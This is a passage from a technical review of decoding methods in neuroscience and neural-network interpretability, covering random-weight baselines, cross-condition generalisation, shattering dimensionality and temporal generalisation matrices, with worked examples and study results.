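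Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how accurately a nonlinear decoder can predict grammatical labels from an untrained network. They compared LSTMs trained on several language tasks with an LSTM left at its random initial weights. The decoder predicted either a word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 labels for the word's grammatical role in the sentence. They also scored a baseline that ignores context and always guesses a word's most frequent label.

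| | Part of speech, all decoder data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertag, all decoder data | Supertag, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label for the word | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| Best trained LSTM | 97.0% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

When the decoder was trained on all the data, the best trained network beat the word baseline on supertags by 21.5 points, and an untrained network with random weights beat it by 13.8. The untrained network lost its advantage when the decoder had little training data. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the decoder had been memorising combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. They tested this by decoding the identity of nearby words from the hidden state, and the untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one.

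### Random networks and cortical recordings

Randomly connected networks can also reproduce decoding results from brains. In one experiment, rodents judged whether a series of pulses came at a high or low rate. Linear decoders predicted their choices from the activity of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex with about 70 to 85% accuracy, and excitatory and inhibitory neurons were equally informative. These results had suggested specific wiring between groups of neurons that favour each choice.

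*Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (Sederberg and Nemenman, 2019) simulated the task with untrained networks of 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory units, in which any two units had a 20% chance of a connection. A linear classifier had to distinguish 8 pulses per second from 16, using only units that received no pulses directly. It was 83% accurate in the example network and 69% to 86% accurate across 14 such networks. Excitatory and inhibitory units did about equally well here too. As in the recordings, units with the same preference had more strongly correlated noise than units with opposite preferences.

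The match in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier did not need the network to track the rate over time. Sederberg and Nemenman made each pulse about twice as strong at the low rate to keep average activity equal for the two rates. As they acknowledge, the first pulse therefore already carried information about the answer.

Enel and colleagues modelled a harder task, in which monkeys searched by trial and error for the one rewarded target among four, then repeated the correct choice several times. The model was a reservoir of 1,000 units, with trained outputs that fed its choices back into it. They tested whether each unit's response to the chosen target depended on the phase (search or repetition), a nonlinear form of mixed selectivity. It did in 99.9% of the units, compared with 28 of 85 neurons (33%) in the monkeys' dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of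 the prefrontal system. Adding noise to the model's inputs brought its overall pattern of selectivity closer to the monkeys', but the model then performed the task poorly.

Both groups suggest that random connectivity could explain the brain data. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because a random network does contain information that a later stage can learn to use. Without noise, the reservoir model made suboptimal choices on only 0.11% of trials after training on a regular search order, although its internal connections stayed random. Decoding a variable from such a network is a false finding only if the researcher attributes the variable's presence to learning or specialised wiring inside the network.

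Similar accuracy is weak evidence that cortex works this way, since networks with specific wiring could match the recordings too. Sederberg and Nemenman propose changing the pulse rates as a better test. When they changed the rates to 10 and 20 pulses per second, an average of 22% of the units gained or lost selectivity, whereas neurons wired into fixed groups for "high" and "low" should keep their preferences.

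Enel and colleagues' data also suggest that random connections don't fully explain the monkeys' neural responses. In the two monkeys, 12% and 24% of feedback-related neurons responded most strongly to the first reward after a search, which was the signal to stop searching. Only about 1% of reservoir units did so, no more than expected by chance, yet a trained readout could extract the signal in all 30 simulations. Random connections can explain why the information is present, but probably not why so many neurons respond strongly to it. Enel and colleagues suggest that learning amplified the signal.

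### Testing against randomised networks

Researchers can easily randomise an artificial network to get an untrained copy for comparison, which neuroscientists cannot do with the brain they record from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) opens with an AI version of the salmon, a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple decoder could still use its activity to predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The paper proposes a formal test that fits the same decoder to the trained network and to B randomised copies. The p-value is calculated with the same formula as for shuffled labels, using the randomised copies in place of the shuffles.

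The paper applied the test to three decoding results for transformers, with 100 randomised copies each:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised copies.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better.
- For the latitude and longitude of named places, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised the later layers of a model called Pythia. The word vectors alone already explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, and the trained final layers were clearly better than that.

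Training sometimes adds almost nothing to decoding scores. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) decoded chemical properties from a network that designs molecules. Decoding from an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of decoding from the trained network on every property, and slightly higher on molecular size and weight.

Comparing a trained network with one random network is not enough, because random networks' scores vary. Of Sederberg and Nemenman's 14 random networks, one scored 69% and the best scored 86%. A trained network with 84% accuracy would look impressive beside the first, but comparing it with all 14 would give a p-value of at least 2/15, or 0.13.

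The scale of the random weights also affects the comparison, especially in gated networks. In a GRU with small random weights and no bias terms, the update gates are all close to 0.5, so each unit keeps about half of its old activity at each step and about a thousandth after ten steps. A trained GRU with gates near 0.9 keeps about a third after ten steps. Any remembered variable could be decoded more accurately from the trained network just because its memory lasts longer. Random networks with similar gate values, or with the trained weights shuffled within each matrix, would make a fairer baseline.

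*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained network, and recommends that researchers report which they chose. Tests for abstract formats need a different baseline that keeps the conditions distinguishable but randomises their geometry.

### What a random-weight control cannot rule out

A trained network may have learned a variable even if decoding it is no more accurate than from a random network. Hewitt and Liang decoded parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors. The accuracies were almost equal, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Word identity was harder to decode from the trained layer, so the decoder must have relied more on something else ELMo had learned.

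Decoding a variable better from a trained network than from random networks does not show that the variable is a major part of how the trained network organises its activity. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that the variable may be one of many readouts from a rich nonlinear mixture of the inputs, much as in reservoir computing. In its simulation, a network trained to report certain variables made them equally decodable with or without a penalty on the readout weights, but without the penalty, much of the network's activity varied in ways unrelated to them.

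The comparison with random networks also does not show that the trained network uses the variable. Suppose a task depends only on where a cue appeared, and training lengthens the network's memory for everything about the cue. The cue's colour then becomes easier to decode than in random networks, although it has no effect on the output. Even when the network does use a variable, the decoder may have found a direction in activity that the network does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that decoders without a penalty on their weights are especially prone to this. In any finite sample, an unused direction will correlate slightly with the variable by chance, and an unpenalised decoder can use that correlation by giving it large weights.

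## Testing whether a variable is represented in an abstract format

A condition is one combination of the task's variables, such as a given stimulus in a given context. Held-out trials usually come from the same conditions as the training trials. A decoder of context can then do well even if the population's responses to the conditions in one context have nothing in common, because it was trained on examples of every condition. A stricter test is to train the decoder on some conditions and test it on others. If it still decodes the variable well, the variable is in an abstract format. Whether it does depends on how the population combines that variable with the others.

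### Mixed selectivity

A neuron or unit has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on several variables at once. Mixed selectivity is common in the prefrontal cortex, and Rigotti, Barak and colleagues argued in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013) that it is an advantage there. The neurons from the introduction with activities s + c and s − c have linear mixed selectivity, because each variable has the same effect whatever the value of the other. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other.

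Nonlinear mixing lets a linear readout solve more tasks. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B, then a second picture, A′ or B′, and should respond only if A is followed by A′ or B by B′. This is the equal-or-different problem from the GRU example, and thresholding a weighted sum of the two variables can't solve it. The readout can solve it with input from an additional neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only after A, because that neuron's activity depends on the product of the two variables.

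If neurons mix two binary variables only linearly, the four conditions lie in a plane, at the corners of a parallelogram. A linear readout can then produce 14 of the 16 ways of assigning yes or no to the conditions. The two exceptions are exclusive or (XOR), which is "yes" when the variables differ, and its opposite. Nonlinear mixing can move the four corners out of a single plane, which makes all 16 possible. Rigotti and colleagues found that prefrontal activity was high-dimensional in this sense while monkeys performed a memory task, and that the dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

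Nonlinear mixing also protects a code against noise. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes for stimuli with K features, in which each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. The squared distance between the responses to the two most similar stimuli, divided by the sum of squared firing rates, is 2O/K. For example, if the features are colour and shape, with two values each, a code with O = 1 has one neuron for red, another for squares, and so on, and the ratio is 1. The ratio rises to 2 when O = 2 and each neuron responds to a combination, such as red squares. However, a larger O can require many more neurons. Six features with ten values each require 60 neurons when O = 1 and a million when O = 6.

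Units in artificial recurrent networks have mixed selectivity too. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that about 22% of the units in a trained recurrent network responded to both the task rule and the sensory stimulus. Mixed selectivity is not evidence of learning, though, since nearly every unit in Enel and colleagues' random reservoir had it.

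Random nonlinear mixing makes generalisation worse. If every condition produces its own unrelated pattern of activity, a linear readout can learn any grouping of the conditions, but what it learns about context from some conditions doesn't help it decode context in the rest.

### Three measures of geometry

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured both sides of this trade-off in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. There are 35 ways to split their experiment's eight conditions into two groups of four. Each split, called a balanced dichotomy, defines a two-valued variable. A few of these variables, such as context, matter in the task, but most have no simple name.

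Shattering dimensionality is the accuracy of linear decoders averaged over all balanced dichotomies. For each of the 35, the researcher trains a decoder on some trials from all eight conditions and tests it on other trials from those conditions. The average is 0.5 if no dichotomy is decodable and 1 if all of them are perfectly decodable. If the conditions lie at the corners of a box, with one edge direction for each of three variables, a linear decoder can perfectly separate only seven of the 35 dichotomies. These are the three variables themselves and the four groupings that put one corner together with its three neighbours.

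Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. For a given dichotomy, the researcher trains a linear decoder to separate the two sides using three of the four conditions on each side, then tests it on the two remaining conditions. CCGP is the average accuracy over all 16 ways to choose the training conditions.

The parallelism score is the degree to which a variable's coding directions are parallel across conditions, and computing it requires no decoder. The researcher averages the activity in each condition, pairs each of the four conditions on one side with one on the other, and takes the difference between the two averages in each pair. Scaling each difference to length 1 gives four coding directions, v₁ to v₄. The score is the average cosine of the six angles between them. There are 24 ways to form the pairs, and Bernardi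 and colleagues use the one with the highest average:

parallelism score = max over pairings of (1/6) Σ vᵢ·vⱼ, with the sum over i < j.

CCGP should be compared with its value for activity that contains the variable but in no particular arrangement. Shuffling the labels doesn't provide this baseline because it removes the variable from the data. Bernardi and colleagues therefore moved each condition's average activity to a random position, keeping the total variance between conditions and much of the noise around each average. Context can usually still be decoded from such data, while CCGP varies around 0.5. They called a variable abstract only if its CCGP differed significantly from that of these random arrangements.

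### A worked example

Let context c and value v each be 1 or −1, and let three neurons have the average activity

(c, v, e × cv).

The number e sets the strength of the nonlinear mixing. At e = 0 the four conditions form a flat square, and a larger e bends the square out of its plane.

Train a context decoder using only v = 1. The two training points are (1, 1, e) and (−1, 1, −e), so the coding direction is (1, 0, e), and the threshold halfway between the points is 0. At v = −1, the activity is (c, −1, −ec), and the decoder's output is

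c × 1 + (−ec) × e = c(1 − e²).

The output has the correct sign for both contexts when e is below 1, is zero for both when e = 1, and has the wrong sign for both when e is above 1. The coding direction at v = −1 is (1, 0, −e), so the cosine between the two directions is (1 − e²)/(1 + e²).

An XOR decoder needs only the third neuron, whose sign shows whether c and v are equal. Without noise, this decoder works for every e above 0. So for any e between 0 and 1, context is in an abstract format while all three balanced dichotomies (context, value and XOR) are linearly decodable. In the table, each neuron has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary decoding means training on all four conditions.

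| e | Context, ordinary decoding | Context, tested at the other value | XOR, ordinary decoding | Shattering dimensionality | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 50% | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 91% | 84% | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 98% | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 8% | 99.9% | 0.98 | −0.38 |

Ordinary decoding accuracy for context is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish these geometries. At e = 0.5, CCGP and shattering dimensionality are both high. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of distortions produces this combination.

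(The example leaves out training pairs that differ in both context and value, since a decoder trained on such a pair can't tell which of the two variables it should follow.)

The roles of the variables reverse when e is above 1. A decoder of XOR trained at one value generalises to the other, but decoders of context and value don't generalise. At e = 1, the four points are all equally far apart, so the three variables are geometrically equivalent.

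The parallelism score would not detect the inversion in the last row. Pairing each condition with the one that differs in both context and value gives the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), whose cosine is 0. Since the score is the maximum over pairings, it is 0 for every e of 1 or more. CCGP falls below 0.5 in that row, so it distinguishes an inverted code from an unrelated one.

Parallel coding directions also don't guarantee generalisation. Let the average activity of two neurons be (c + kv, v). The coding direction for context is (1, 0) at both values, and the parallelism score is 1. But a decoder trained at v = 1 puts its threshold at k, and at v = −1 the activity of the first neuron is c − k. If k is more than 0.5, both contexts fall below the threshold and accuracy drops to 50%. The decoder fails because changing the value also shifts activity along the coding direction for context.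 Subtracting the average activity at each value before decoding fixes this, so the failure is easy to distinguish from the one at e = 1.

### Context in the monkey brain

In Bernardi and colleagues' experiment, monkeys held down a button and then saw one of four familiar images. They had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses earned a reward for only two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched without warning, which reversed the correct action for every image. For two of the images, the switch also reversed whether a correct response earned a reward. Nothing on the screen showed the context in the trials the researchers analysed.

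The monkeys did worse than chance on the first image after a switch, since they were still following the old rules. After seeing the rules change for one image, they performed above chance on the others, including images they had not yet seen since the switch. They had inferred that the rest of the rules had changed too.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. They first analysed the 900 milliseconds ending just before the neurons could respond to a new image, when activity reflects the context and the value and action of the previous trial. Nearly all 35 dichotomies were decodable, and the shattering dimensionality was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate. Few dichotomies had a CCGP above chance.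 Context and value did in all three areas, and action did in the two prefrontal areas. Action was decodable in the hippocampus, but not in an abstract format.

They also tested whether the eight conditions could lie at the corners of a box. They simulated boxes with side lengths adjusted to give the same CCGP for context, value and action as in the recordings. In all 100 simulations for each area, the box had a lower shattering dimensionality than the recordings. The real arrangement therefore resembled the bent square more than the flat one.

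In the 900 milliseconds after the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to between 0.88 and 0.89 in all three areas. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, context was still decodable with an accuracy of about 0.9, but its CCGP was at chance, as in the worked example at e = 1. Context was only weakly abstract in the anterior cingulate and remained more abstract in the hippocampus. Choosing an action requires combining context and image nonlinearly, because neither determines the correct response alone. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that this mixing raised the dimensionality, but they could not test this directly because the decision happened too quickly for a CCGP analysis.

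The link with behaviour is less certain. When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context in the period before the image was lower by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. These drops were statistically significant, while those in ordinary decoding accuracy were not. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that performance is related to the geometry. But ordinary accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same three areas, which is almost as much in the two prefrontal areas, and these estimates were about three times as noisy. Context was therefore less abstract on error trials, but the information about it may also have decreased.

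Another limit is that Bernardi and colleagues combined neurons from different recording sessions, so their data, like those of Hung and colleagues, mostly lack noise correlations. The monkeys had also experienced all eight conditions many times, so the held-out conditions were new only to the decoder. It is therefore an assumption that CCGP predicts how an animal would behave in a new situation.

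### Human hippocampus

Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, gave a similar task to people with electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. The patients had to learn which of two responses each image required and whether it earned 5 or 25 cents, and both depended on a hidden context. The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 patients, according to their summary, *The shape of our thoughts*. In sessions where patients inferred the new rules after the context switched, the hippocampus represented both context and stimulus in an abstract format. None of the other areas, including the medial frontal cortex, showed this effect, whereas Bernardi and colleagues had found context in an abstract format in all three areas they recorded in monkeys. One possible reason is that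 the monkeys had practised the task extensively and the patients had not.

Some patients worked out the rules by themselves, and others received verbal instructions. The hippocampal geometry was abstract in both cases, which shows that an abstract geometry can form without long practice.

Neither CCGP nor the parallelism score shows whether single neurons are specialised. Rotating all the points in the space of activities leaves the distances and angles between them unchanged, but it can make neurons that each responded to one variable respond to several. Bernardi and colleagues rarely saw neurons that responded to a single variable. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared pictures in different contexts, and concluded that distinct groups of neurons carry the item and the context. Both kinds of population can represent context in an abstract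 format, so the findings are compatible.

Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, used CCGP to compare the codes for different objects' positions. They recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients who steered an avatar with a joystick to catch fleeing prey. When there were two prey, the patients could choose which one to chase. The researchers trained a linear decoder to tell whether the patient's own avatar was on the left or the right of the screen, and then applied it to activity related to other positions. They also trained decoders on the position of the chosen prey and of the patient's gaze:

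| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own avatar | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Own avatar | Other prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Other prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Own avatar | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Other prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

The score of 0.32 is significantly below chance, so the decoder tended to confuse left with right for the prey that the patient was not chasing. Chericoni and colleagues count this as generalisation with a reversed axis. The two codes are related, since reversing the decoder's answers would make it 68% accurate. But a downstream neuron would need information about which prey the activity referred to before it could reverse the answer. Position is therefore not in an abstract format across the two prey by Bernardi and colleagues' definition, because a single linear decoder does not work for both.

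Part of the transfer may also come from the game itself. The avatar follows the chosen prey, and the patients mostly looked at either the avatar or the prey, so the positions of avatar, prey and gaze tend to coincide. Chericoni and colleagues estimated each neuron's response to these positions jointly to separate them, but they acknowledge that gaze is closely associated with the other positions. An experiment in which the positions vary independently would give clearer evidence.

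### Changes during learning

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two monkeys starting in the first session of a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and an XOR rule determined whether a reward followed. For example, a blue square and a green diamond led to a reward, but a blue diamond and a green square did not. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, and they increasingly looked away when no reward was coming, which showed that they were learning.

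In the earliest sessions, colour, shape and XOR were all decodable, and the neurons' selectivity resembled a random nonlinear mixture. Over about five weeks, colour and shape became harder to decode, but XOR did not. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the neurons shifted towards responding mainly to XOR. A population that responds mainly to XOR corresponds to a very large e in the worked example. When Wójcik and colleagues simulated such a population, decoders of XOR generalised across colours and shapes, while decoders of colour and shape scored below chance on new conditions.

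An increase in CCGP for XOR could simply reflect the expectation of a reward, since XOR determined the reward. Wójcik and colleagues therefore introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, that played the same roles as blue and green. They trained a decoder to tell which shape rule was in force with one pair of colours and tested it on the other pair. They used only activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming. Ordinary decoding of the rule was equally accurate early and late in learning, so the information was there from the start. Learning changed its format, and generalisation between the colour pairs increased until it was about as good as ordinary decoding.

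Wójcik and colleagues found that dimensionality fell as the format became abstract, while Bernardi and colleagues found high dimensionality and abstraction together. The difference may come from the tasks. In Wójcik and colleagues' experiment, the width of the shapes was always irrelevant and the animals faced the complete task from the beginning. In many other experiments, a variable matters in some blocks of trials and not in others, so it is useful for the brain to keep representing it. Wójcik and colleagues suggest this explanation, but no experiment has yet varied the training while keeping the rest of the task the same.

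### Feedforward networks

Researchers know what an artificial network was trained to report, so they can check whether CCGP identifies it. Bernardi and colleagues trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were larger than 4. In the second hidden layer, all 35 dichotomies of the digits were decodable, and shattering dimensionality was 0.96. Only the two trained variables had a CCGP significantly above that of random arrangements, and the parallelism score identified the same two.

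This is good evidence that CCGP can identify the variables that training has organised a layer around, which ordinary decoding cannot do. The network didn't need an abstract format to produce the right answers, since the output units could have used any of the 35 dichotomies.

A variable can also become abstract without the network being trained to output it. Bernardi and colleagues trained another network on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, using reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Context was not explicit in the network's input or output, yet it became abstract in the last layer in a considerable fraction of the training runs. Because the results varied between runs, a single trained network would have been poor evidence of whether context tends to become abstract. Bernardi and colleagues describe this model, too, as a multi-layer network rather than a recurrent one.

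In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) investigated which kind of training produces this format. Each stimulus had five underlying variables. A trained network could simply preserve an abstract format already present in its input, so they first scrambled the variables nonlinearly into a code with nearly 200 dimensions, in which about 4% of the input units were active at a time. On this input, decoders trained on one half of the stimulus range did poorly on the other half.

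Johnston and Fusi then trained a feedforward network to perform several yes-or-no tasks on the scrambled input. Each task divided the space of the five variables with a randomly oriented flat boundary. After training on one task, activity in the layer before the output had collapsed to a single dimension. With two tasks, the layer mainly represented two combinations of the variables, in an abstract format. With at least as many tasks as variables, it represented all five variables in an abstract format, and decoders trained on half of the range generalised to the other half. The network also developed abstract representations when they trained it by reinforcement learning.

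The number of tasks matters because each task depends on only one direction in the space of variables. With a single task, the network can discard everything else about the stimulus. Five randomly chosen directions cover all five dimensions, so the network has to keep information about all of them. This explains why the network keeps the information, but not why it arranges it in nearly straight lines. The evidence for that arrangement comes from the simulations, in which every task was related to the same five variables.

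Johnston and Fusi note that recurrent networks trained on many tasks often reuse parts of their activity across related tasks, but that earlier studies had not measured how abstract the reused representations were. Their result makes abstraction plausible in such networks but does not demonstrate it.

### Time and location in recurrent networks

Bi and Zhou (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*. They trained recurrent networks with 256 units. In one task, the network received a pulse at some location and a second pulse 600 to 1,200 milliseconds later. After a delay and a "go" signal, it had to wait for the same interval and then respond at the same location. While it waited, its hidden state had to track both the location and the elapsed time.

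Bi and Zhou measured how strongly the network mixed time and location. They averaged the activity over locations and computed its variance over time, and averaged the activity over time and computed its variance over locations. Subtracting both from the total variance leaves the mixed variance. If this is zero, the activity is a function of time plus a function of location, so changing the location shifts the hidden state's whole path without altering its shape. In the example (c, v, e × cv), the variances are 1 for context, 1 for value and e² for the mixture, so the mixed share is e²/(2 + e²), which is 11% at e = 0.5 and a third at e = 1.

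In the trained networks, the mixed variance was smaller than the variance due to either time or location, and the main directions for time and location were nearly perpendicular. The hidden states therefore form a grid of approximate rectangles, the continuous counterpart of the flat square.

Bi and Zhou then trained a decoder to read elapsed time from activity at one location and tested it at others, where it performed above chance. Across networks, its errors were larger when the mixed variance was higher and when the two main directions were further from a right angle. A second decoder shifted the activity at the new location so that its average matched that of the training data. Its errors also grew with the mixed variance, but depended only weakly on the angle. These results match the two ways generalisation failed in the worked examples, because subtracting averages corrects for a slanted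 grid but not for one bent by nonlinear mixing. Bi and Zhou obtained similar results when they decoded location at times not used in training, which is a form of cross-temporal decoding.

These networks had to track both variables to perform the task, so the results may not extend to variables that a network could ignore. Bi and Zhou also defined chance as random guessing, which is a weaker baseline than networks with random weights.

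### Applying the measures to hidden states

The three measures need some adjustment for artificial recurrent networks. In a noiseless network, tiny differences can inflate shattering dimensionality just as they inflate ordinary decoding accuracy. In the worked example without noise, shattering dimensionality is 1 even when e is 0.001. Varying the inputs within each condition limits this effect, as the different handwritten versions of each digit did in Bernardi and colleagues' network. Adding a little noise to the hidden state before decoding would also help, provided the researcher reports how much.

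CCGP can also be high without any learning. If the input has separate units for context and value, a random network that mixes the two almost linearly will preserve their arrangement. A CCGP test therefore needs the same controls as ordinary decoding, run on the raw input and on a random network.

Gates, however, can make a representation less abstract. A GRU's gates can compute products such as cv, which the third neuron carries in the worked example. A GRU could therefore represent context in an abstract format before an input arrives and lose that format during the update that combines context with the input, much as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did when the image appeared. Measuring CCGP at a single step, or averaging the hidden state over many steps, could miss such a change.

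Artificial networks also make it easier to test the assumption that CCGP predicts behaviour in new situations. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to be very difficult to test in animals, because each animal would have to face many novel situations during the recordings. With recurrent networks, a researcher can leave some combinations of context and stimulus out of the training data, measure CCGP on the remaining combinations, and check whether networks with higher CCGP respond more accurately to the omitted ones.

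## Decoding across time

Researchers can test whether different moments share a code by training a decoder on activity at one time and applying it at another, just as they test whether different conditions share a code by leaving some out of the training data. A monkey that remembers a cue for three seconds must retain the information throughout, but the pattern of activity that carries it may change. A recurrent network may also carry the same information in different patterns, because its hidden state changes with every word it reads.

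### The temporal generalisation matrix

*Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes a systematic way to test decoders across time. The researcher trains a separate decoder at each of T time points and tests every decoder at all T of them. The scores form a T × T table, the temporal generalisation matrix, with a row for each training time and a column for each testing time. The diagonal holds the scores of ordinary decoding, in which each decoder is trained and tested at the same time point.

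| Shape of the matrix | Activity that produces it |
|---|---|
| A square block of high scores | One pattern that persists |
| High scores only near the diagonal | A chain of different patterns, each of them brief |
| A separate patch of high scores away from the diagonal | A pattern that disappears and returns |
| Patches below chance | A pattern that returns with its sign reversed |

A persisting pattern and a chain can have identical diagonals, so ordinary decoding can't distinguish them. In one experiment that King and Dehaene describe, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was either the same or different, while sensors recorded their brains' magnetic fields. Decoders could distinguish the two cases from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound, but each decoder worked only briefly, which gave a diagonal matrix. The late response to rare melodies gave a square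 matrix. Decoding can also reverse, as when a decoder of a picture's position, trained on the moment the picture appeared, scored below chance when the picture vanished. King and Dehaene list the cause of such reversals as an open question.

The matrix needs new test trials even when the test time differs from the training time, because activity at neighbouring times in the same trial is similar. For language, this means keeping whole sentences out of the training data, as *From Thought to Action* (2025) did in a study of language production. To score the decoder, King and Dehaene prefer the area under the curve (AUC) to accuracy. For two classes, the AUC is the probability that the decoder's output is higher for a random example of one class than for a random example of the other. It is 0.5 at chance and 0 for a complete reversal. If all the outputs rise by the same amount between two times,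 accuracy may drop to 50% because every trial lands on the same side of the threshold, but the AUC stays the same.

### A state that rotates

Let a remembered variable s be 1 or −1, and let two units have the average activity

h(t) = s × (cos 30t°, sin 30t°).

A recurrent network without the tanh would do this if its recurrent weights rotated the hidden state by 30 degrees at every step. A decoder trained at step 0 has weights (1, 0), so its output at step t is s × cos 30t°, which is zero at step 3 and −s at step 6. No information has been lost, because a decoder trained at step t, with weights (cos 30t°, sin 30t°), works as well at that step as the first one did at step 0. The matrix has stripes parallel to the diagonal that alternate between above and below chance, and the pattern repeats every 12 steps.

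No linear decoder, even one trained on all the steps together, averages better than 50% accuracy over a full turn, because the states for s = 1 and s = −1 cover the same circle.

If we add a third unit whose activity is always s, the weights (0, 0, 1) recover s at every step, no matter how the other two units change. In the table, each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

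| Step | Two units, decoder from step 0 | Three units, decoder from step 0 | Three units, weights (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 2 | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 | 16% | 76% | 98% |
| 6 | 2% | 50% | 98% |

Even with the third unit, the decoder trained at step 0 performs at chance by step 6. It gives equal weight to the first and third units because both were informative at step 0, but at step 6 their contributions cancel. But a decoder trained on all the steps together finds the fixed readout, because the rotating part averages out.

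A fixed readout can exist even if no part of the activity is constant. Suppose three units pass the variable along a chain, so that their activities are (s, 0, 0), then (0, s, 0), then (0, 0, s). A decoder trained at any one step is at chance at the other two, but the weights (1, 1, 1) give s at every step. These weights also add up the noise from all three units, which lowers accuracy from 98% to 88%. In general, some fixed set of weights works whenever the coding directions at the different times are linearly independent. No fixed weights work for the two rotating units, because their coding direction at step 6 is exactly opposite to the one at step 0.

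### Interpreting a failed transfer

A decoder trained at one time may fail at another because the information has faded, even if the code is unchanged. In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) therefore call a code dynamic only if decoding across two times is significantly worse than decoding within each of them. If they compared it only with decoding at the training time, they would mistake a weaker signal for a changed code.

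A change in the noise can also make transfer fail. For example, two units might have Δ = (1, 0) and noise variances of 1 at both times, so that only the first unit responds to the variable. If the noise correlation is 0.9 at the first time, the best weights are (1, −0.9) and give 87% accuracy. If the correlation is −0.9 at the second time, the same weights give 61%, although a new decoder would again reach 87%. This is a particular concern for a noiseless recurrent network, because the covariance across inputs may change with every word.

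If a decoder trained at one time fails at another, even though the variable can be decoded well at both times, a downstream neuron with the first decoder's weights would misread the later activity. A different fixed readout might still work at both times, and the system itself may not rely on a changing code.

### Prefrontal cortex during a delay

In *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013) analysed 627 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys had learned to pair three cues with three targets. Each trial began with a cue, and after a delay the monkeys saw a series of pictures and had to respond to the target paired with that cue.

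Decoders trained on activity from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue appeared could identify the cue until about 200 milliseconds, then fell to chance. Yet decoders trained and tested at the same time were most accurate at around 230 milliseconds and stayed fairly accurate into the delay. The code then became stable, and decoders trained at 400 to 450 milliseconds kept working during the delay, when the neurons' average firing had largely returned to baseline. None of these decoders worked on the response to the target, so the delay activity was not an early copy of that response.

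Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, looked directly for a fixed readout. They used recordings from monkeys that had to remember the location of a spot (645 neurons) or the frequency of a vibration on the finger (479 neurons) over a three-second delay. They averaged each neuron's activity over the whole delay, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages varied most across stimuli. This gave a plane for location and a line for frequency. As in the example with three units, averaging over time reduces the influence of activity that changes during the delay.

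Activity within this plane or line was fairly stable, while the population as a whole changed strongly in other directions. Murray and colleagues compared this plane or line with one refitted every quarter of a second. On average, the refitted one captured more of the variation between stimuli at the time it was fitted to, but less at times more than half a second away. It also gave substantially better decoding during the cue and early delay, so part of the code was changing then.

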